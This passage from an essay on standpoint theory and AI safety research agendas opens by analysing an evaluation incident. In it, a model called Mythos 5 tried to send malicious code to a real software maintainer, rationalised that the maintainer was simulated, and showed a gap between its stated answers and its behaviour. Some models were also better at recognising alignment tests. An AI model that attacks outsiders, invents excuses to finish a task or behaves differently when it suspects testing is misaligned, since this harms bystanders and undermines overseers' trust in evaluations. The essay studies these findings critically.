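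When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often answered that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and gave bad reasons. Several of these were ordinary features of a small project:

| What the model took as a sign of a staged project | Share of answers | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for an AI coding assistant among the files | 90% | The maintainer uses one |
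| A profile that invites contributions | 49% | Many programmers welcome help |
| Changes proposed and approved by the same person within about a minute | 45% | The maintainer works with AI tools |
| Very few downloads | 43% | Few people use the project |

Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with the first of these. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the projects a model finds are staged, and that 80 per cent of staged projects contain such instructions. If 40 per cent of real projects contain them too, finding them raises the probability that a project is staged only from 1 to about 2 per cent:

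$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.4} \approx 0.02$$

If only 1 per cent of real projects contained them, the answer would be about 45 per cent. So the inference depends on what real maintainers usually do, which they know from their daily work. Järviniemi and colleagues also knew this and did not need a theory of marginalized lives to notice the mistake.

Starting from the maintainer does raise a further question, which is whether people who work alone on obscure software are more likely to become targets because they look less real. A project backed by a large company has many users, several reviewers and a public staff, so it shows few of these signs. A team could test this by replaying the same scenario with projects of different sizes.

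A project's size may well make no difference to whether Mythos 5 goes ahead with an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model was engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. All the invalid reasons they recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model was only looking for an excuse, it would find different ones in a bigger project and still attack. Size might still affect which target the model chooses.

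### What the maintainer could and could not see

The maintainer recognized bad code without knowing anything about the model's reasoning. But no maintainer could have discovered the gap between what Mythos 5 did and what it said when questioned, because that required replays, control of the model's context, and access to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting).

Even with all of that, the result depended on the question. Six of seven models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour when Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the attack would harm a real person, but only three did when they asked whether the maintainer was real. Both results can be correct, though a maintainer would probably care more about the first because it is about the harm.

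A maintainer would also care why a model holds back, because practical obstacles will protect people less as models become more capable. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in 32 per cent. When Mythos 5 stopped short, the reasons it gave in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. Opus 5, which attacked in 1 per cent of runs, mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

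Anthropic's newer models attacked less often, but they were also better at recognizing alignment tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real. People who encounter a model outside a test need the improvement to hold even when the model doesn't think it is being tested.

### AISI as an object of study

AISI's account of its own part in the incident fits Harding's second demand rather well. Open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in this kind of testing. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment as the models improved. Another institute that repeated the evaluation under the same rules would have had no reason to question them unless it also had an accident, as several organizations did. Järviniemi and colleagues list related incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI,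 Meta and Google.

But the assumption came to light because AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic. Harding would expect a critic from the margins to expose it, and no such critic was involved. The remedies are also ordinary security engineering. AISI is adding tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during the test, and checks that the intended solution works.

These measures should protect maintainers, but they leave open whether evaluators owe anything to the strangers a test might reach. A university that runs an experiment on people normally needs approval from an ethics committee, which asks what could happen to them and whether they have agreed to it. The subjects of AISI's experiment were agents, so it would have been easy to miss that people were subjects too. AISI worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to notify the users the model had contacted.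 A maintainer might reasonably ask for a rule, agreed in advance, about how soon that must happen and who pays for the time spent checking the code. AISI concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier, and some of that vigilance came from people who had never agreed to provide it.

### Is a bystander marginalized?

The maintainer probably isn't marginalized in Harding's main sense. Harding means people whom a society ranks low by race, class, gender or something similar, and being the target of a stray AI agent is not a social rank. Maintaining public software takes a scarce skill, and the maintainer also had the power that mattered most, which was to refuse the code.

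Harding gives some support for a wider reading. She also writes of people whom scientific communities have marginalized, and the maintainer had no say in AISI's test, didn't know about it and bore part of the risk. But by that standard AI developers marginalize nearly everyone, including bankers and generals, so "marginalized" no longer helps a team decide where to start.

It seems better to call the maintainer a bystander and to accept that a bystander's position can be informative without being marginal. The maintainer is useful here because they are outside the test, and Longino's case for outside criticism already covers that. The same applies to the risk of extinction, where everyone is a potential victim and very few people take part in the decisions.

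A team that wanted a marginalized starting point could look for the maintainers least able to resist pressure. One might work alone and unpaid, in a second language, on a small tool that a hospital's software depends on. When five accounts complain that she is being unfair to a new contributor, she has no colleague to ask and no money for a security review. She may also have learned that people stop offering help to a maintainer with a reputation for being difficult.

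## Whether the resulting agendas differ from existing ones

In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. A question that starts from the experience of a data rater or a frightened wife isn't new if a list like theirs already includes it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of the meeting, has three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It deliberately leaves out policy research. The document covers more than rogue superintelligence. It lists nine subjects for field tests: deepfakes, labour, inequality, market concentration, misinformation, polarisation, privacy, mental health and education. However, it covers all nine in one sentence and devotes five headings to the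 control of very powerful systems.

The 2026 edition, which came out of a second meeting that May, has a fourth part, on societal resilience, and new priorities on mental health and image-based abuse. Its contributors want safety benchmarks in many languages and want studies of AI's effects to consider the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI. They call research on societal impacts "greatly under-emphasized". They also warn against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for balancing people's views distract from the question of who holds power over AI.

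Developers' own rules, published as frontier safety frameworks, are narrower. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, a company might promise tighter security for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Silva and Oduro (2026) report in *Whose Safety?* that the frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. The two exceptions they mention are the chipmaker NVIDIA, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and the language model developer Cohere, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is broader than the frameworks, since it groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

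The British government made a choice similar to the developers'. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

There is no single existing agenda to compare with, because the frameworks largely ignore inequality and the Singapore documents do not.

### What safety researchers publish

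Researchers may also ignore the agendas, so Silva and Oduro counted what researchers publish. They take their theory from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter rather than from Harding. Wynter argues that the modern West treats the white bourgeois man as though he were humanity in general, and defines Black and Indigenous people as less than human. Silva and Oduro suspect that AI safety researchers who want to save humanity have this man in mind.

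They turned the suspicion into three expectations and stated what would count against each. They expected that research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety research was growing, that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models with little evidence from people, and that researchers would describe racial harm as bias rather than as a safety problem.

They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning. A second pass, with a longer prompt, removed papers that treated ethics or safety as a side issue, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

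Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. In 2025 it overtook ethics, which had 1,213. The two groups of papers use very different evidence:

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| include human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| include audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
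| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, 6 of them only as a dataset attribute, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focus on race, but only 3 of those describe the racial harm in terms of safety. Even the research showing that detoxification harms speakers of African American English presents this as an ethical problem rather than a safety problem.

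Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while interpretability, red teaming and alignment training account for 72 per cent. On these figures, few of the field's conference papers are mainly about catastrophe, although its most prominent arguments are.

### How far to trust the counts

The result depends heavily on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro define it narrowly, close to the developers' frameworks, and so count work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. They acknowledge that this makes it "partly true by construction" that research on race counts as ethics, and they offer three measures meant not to depend on the definition.

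One of these measures, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on the definition, which had already classified the papers most likely to mention race as ethics papers. If safety papers named Black communities as often as ethics papers do, about 40 would name them. None do, but the sorting explains some of that gap. The other two measures, where the papers appeared and how they describe the harm, are more convincing. Three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of the race-focused papers but only 2.5 per cent of all papers.

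The number of papers that count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, had classed 1,882 of the same papers as safety. Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27 per cent of these as safety. It put most of the rest in reliability or general machine learning, and about 180 in ethics.

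The study also covers only abstracts from the main programmes of conferences. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, where much of the research on dangerous capabilities appears. They would not have counted AISI's and Anthropic's reports on Mythos 5's attack, for example. The figure of 28 is therefore a poor guide to how much work exists on catastrophic risk.

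The coding seems fairly reliable. A second model agreed with the first on 98 per cent of decisions about which papers to keep, but the two agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of a paper. One of the researchers checked 131 labels on which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's label on 96 of them. The researcher also found four papers on Black communities that the study had missed, so the study's count of those papers is a minimum.

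Silva and Oduro conclude that catastrophes differ from biases in who is harmed, not in how severe the harm is. Their data can't show this, because nobody coded severity. The counts do show that safety papers seldom report anything learned by studying people. This is partly to be expected, since someone who studies the inside of a model may not need to interview anyone. But Harding would look for questions in interviews and complaints, and very few of these papers use them.

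Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80 per cent of the collaborations they studied stay within safety or within ethics. If researchers chose partners at random, the figure would be 50 per cent for two groups of equal size and 58 per cent if one group had 70 per cent of the people. A safety researcher is therefore unlikely to hear about an ethics finding from a co-author. This doesn't show that either group is hostile to the other, since most disciplines are somewhat insular.

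### An agenda from Africa, item by item

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes ten kinds of risk and proposes a five-point plan. The team, made up of researchers and practitioners from Africa, criticizes international debates on AI safety for not meaningfully including African views. But they did not use Harding's method. They are experts, mostly at universities and research organizations, and they took their three main headings from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which they call the gold standard. A team that had started from the lives of people who take apart old electronics in Accra might have chosen other headings.

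Their agenda is still a useful comparison, because it came out in the same year as the first Singapore Consensus. The table sorts its ten risks by how that document treats them. The sorting is a judgement, and a few rows could reasonably move:

| Risk in the African agenda | In the 2025 Singapore Consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime and fraud | Tests of how far AI helps attackers | Shared |
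| Manipulation of public opinion | Research on identifying AI-generated content | Shared |
| Unreliable systems | Robustness and truthfulness | Shared |
| Abuse of women and girls | Deepfakes, in a list of topics | Reweighted |
| Bias | Inequality, in the same list | Reweighted |
| Lost jobs | Labour, in the same list | Reweighted |
| Surveillance and election interference by people in power | Privacy, in the same list | Mostly new |
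| Dependence on foreign companies | Market concentration, in the same list | Mostly new |
| Armed drones and other military AI | Nothing | New |
| Emissions, water use and electronic waste | Nothing | New |

Research agendas that cover the same subjects can still contain different questions. Segun and colleagues point out that a power cut can shut down a diagnostic tool while it is in use. A model could pass every robustness test in a laboratory with steady power and still fail in a clinic that has power cuts.

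Both agendas also discuss computer chips. The Singapore Consensus includes research on tracking AI hardware, legal and illegal, to find out who might misuse it. Segun and colleagues ask what happens to the hardware when its owners replace it. They cite an estimate of 15,000 tons of electronic waste at Agbogbloshie, a dump in Accra, and warn of health risks to the people who recycle such waste informally.

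The agendas conflict on user monitoring. The Singapore Consensus recommends research on monitoring users so that companies can identify people who misuse a model. It warns that monitoring may hinder useful red teaming and that clever users may evade it. Segun and colleagues describe activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda who fear their governments' face-recognition cameras, and a Nigerian government that wanted access to Twitter's systems so it could delete posts. Someone who starts from those activists' lives will also see a risk that a government will demand the list of suspicious users.

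Matching items by name can be misleading. "Loss of control" appears in both documents, but under that heading Segun and colleagues write mainly about drones that kill civilians, militants who might hijack military systems, and unsupervised mercenaries. The Singapore Consensus uses the phrase in its usual sense.

The African agenda has no programme for interpretability or for overseeing systems more capable than people, and its list of risks doesn't include biological weapons. Only one of its five proposals is mainly technical research. It is an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages. The other four are a rights-based policy, an African safety institute, public education and an annual forum.

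By 2026 the two agendas had moved closer together. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus covers multilingual safety tests, image-based abuse, and the danger that people will misuse vision models to fly autonomous drones. The 2025 edition lists no African institution among its contributors. The 2026 edition lists Stephanie Kasaon of AI Action Lab, who also co-wrote the African agenda, though this doesn't show that she caused any of the changes.

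### The rater, Ruth and the maintainer

The example questions about the data rater, the household agent and the software maintainer are closer to what Harding's method would produce. They can also be compared with the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

The rater's question is new. The contributors ask how to turn human feedback into automated stand-ins for people, and they warn that human preferences can change and sometimes contradict each other, but they don't mention that raters have employers. A researcher who read only this account might attribute the rater's odd choices to unstable preferences, when a $2 penalty caused them.

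Ruth's problem falls under an existing heading, the handling of disagreements between users. The contributors suggest looking for methods that people already accept, such as voting, but in a household of two, a vote ends in a tie. Treating the problem as a disagreement also turns Daniel's wish to know where Ruth is into a preference to be weighed against hers. Her case adds no new heading to the agenda, but it rules out some answers that would otherwise look fair.

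In the passage relevant to the maintainer, the contributors recommend modeling field tests on clinical drug trials, which start small and expand gradually. Drug trials also require participants' consent, a requirement the agenda leaves out. This is a real gap, but a medical ethicist would have noticed it without standpoint theory.

Anyone who makes up examples like these can steer them towards gaps they already know about. The examples show that the method can produce questions missing from an agenda, but not how often it would do so for someone who wasn't looking for gaps.

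### What else could explain the differences

Much of the difference between the African and Singapore agendas could come from definitions. The Singapore contributors excluded policy, and several of the African items are largely about policy. Researchers also disagree about how broadly to define "safety". *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) cites work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and the internet, where the word covers everyday accidents as well as disasters.

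The writers' disciplines differ too. Many of the Singapore contributors are computer scientists, while several of the African organizations specialize in governance and social research. This could explain some of the difference between the agendas, since governance researchers in London might have produced something like the African list. We can't separate the effect of place from the effect of training without agendas from researchers who share a discipline but work in different places.

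Resources also affect research agendas. Segun and colleagues cite figures that put Africa's share of the world's supercomputers below 1 per cent, and they say this makes complex automated evaluations of frontier models difficult. A team that can't run such evaluations has a practical reason to prioritise other work, however important it thinks they are.

Being far from the main centres doesn't by itself produce an agenda. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied speeches, press releases and national strategies, and found that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety. Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. A minister in a poor country may be marginal in world politics but still have good reason to welcome AI companies.

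Events can also change an agenda without any change of method. The 2026 Singapore contributors attribute many of their additions to a rise in incidents, including sexual deepfakes and suicides in which chatbots played a part. If existing agendas eventually include the same problems, starting from affected people's lives may mainly help researchers find them sooner.

There is a little evidence that the resulting agendas differ from existing ones. The 2026 edition cites a study of posts on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, which found that users began writing much more about emotional dependence on the chatbot nearly six months before journalists reported it. But the study seems to have looked at the posts after the problem was public. A researcher reading the forum at the time would also have seen many complaints that did not turn out to be important.

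### Would a different agenda be better?

Defenders of a narrow agenda can argue that safety researchers need not cover topics that ethics researchers already study. Ethics researchers published almost as many papers in 2025 as safety researchers did, and research on race has consistently made up 5 to 7 per cent of their work. Some defenders also argue that the most severe risks should take priority. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who says that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter."

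The severity argument supports spending a lot on preventing extinction, but it doesn't justify leaving discrimination out of a safety framework. A better argument for narrow frameworks is that companies will take a trigger seriously only if it is fairly rare. If a framework delays a release whenever a model shows any bias, every release will be late, and the company will soon weaken the rule or ignore it.

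Critics can reply that the division of labour is unequal. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which evaluations developers build, and that these evaluations then shape which research gets funded and published. On this view, safety researchers can stop work they consider dangerous, while researchers who study other harms can only object. Some harms also fall between the two groups. If detoxifying a model makes it worse at handling a dialect, the safety team will see toxicity fall and record a success, while the people who would notice the damage work elsewhere.

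The critics seem right that the two sides have unequal power, and the defenders seem right that triggers must be rare. NVIDIA's approach could satisfy both, since the trigger is discrimination "at scale" and the response is a committee review, not an automatic halt. It would be worth finding out whether that committee has ever changed a release.

None of this makes the critics' agenda better as a whole. A health ministry that planned only from the African list would not be preparing for an engineered pandemic, which could do the most damage where hospitals are already short of beds. Silva and Oduro fear that people will read their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into safety on safety's existing terms. A company could then add "racial bias" to its list of automated tests and consider the matter closed.

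### Testing the method with two lists

Existing agendas differ in their definitions, disciplines and funding, so comparing more documents won't isolate the effect of the starting point. An experiment could, and the following design illustrates one with invented numbers.

1. Recruit researchers with similar training and assign them to teams at random.
2. Give some teams conventional material about an AI system, such as its technical documentation and the developer's safety framework.
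3. Give the other teams the same documentation and, in place of the framework, an equal number of pages of interviews and complaints from, for example, benefit claimants and data raters.
4. Allow every team the same time to list the system's hazards.
5. Ask people who don't know which team wrote which list to match the duplicates.

Suppose a conventional team lists 40 hazards and a marginalized-life team lists 30, and that 12 hazards are on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58. Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two catches, and it can also estimate how many hazards there are in total. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 hazards, or 40 per cent. If that is also its success rate for hazards in general, its 40 hazards are 40 per cent of the total:

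$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

So 42 hazards would still be missing. One pair of lists gives only a rough estimate, because the standard error would be about 19 even if the method's assumptions held.

Two teams with identical material would also produce different lists, so the 18 hazards that only the marginalized-life team found don't show that the interviews helped. The experiment needs a second conventional team for comparison. Suppose this team also lists 30 hazards, 24 of which are on the first conventional team's list. It has then added 6 hazards, compared with the marginalized-life team's 18, so the interviews account for about 12.

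The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that finding a hazard on one makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Harding's method is meant to reveal things that the usual material hides, which would break this assumption. Suppose there are 70 hazards: 50 that either kind of material can reveal, and 20 that only the interviews can. The conventional team finds 40 of the 50. The other team finds 15 of the 50 and 15 of the 20. On average, the lists will share 12 hazards (40/50 × 15), and the formula will then give a total of 100 instead of 70.

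The error is more worrying for the control pair. Its estimate is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 hazards, and the two teams have found 46, so they would conclude that their work was nearly finished. They would in fact have missed 24 of the 70 hazards, including 20 that they could not have found from their material. As with the leisure surveys, teams that miss the same things become more confident when their results agree.

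If the interviews help, it may be because they describe real people's experience rather than because those people are marginalized. To test this, a third group of teams could read interviews with prosperous users, such as lawyers and managers. If their lists differed just as much from the conventional ones, that would support Longino's general case for outside criticism more than Harding's case for particular starting points.

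Even then, a defender of Harding could say that reading interviews for a day doesn't give anyone a standpoint. This objection is fair if someone raises it before the results come in. The organizers should ask defenders of the method beforehand how much preparation would be enough, and include some teams that receive that much.

A team can lengthen its list of hazards by splitting "fraud" into five kinds, and a long list of trivial hazards is worth less than one serious warning. Somebody therefore has to rate how severe each hazard is, and the choice of raters could decide the result. AI safety researchers might give low scores to hazards they have never had to live with, and benefit claimants might do the same for a takeover by AI systems because nothing like it has happened to them.

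Two panels, one of each kind, could rate all the hazards without knowing which team had found them. If both panels gave high scores to the additions from the interviews, that would be good evidence for the method. If only the claimants did, the disagreement would be about what counts as serious, and the experiment couldn't settle it. The organizers could check two years later which hazards had occurred, but this would favour common harms over catastrophes, which people have to assess before they happen.
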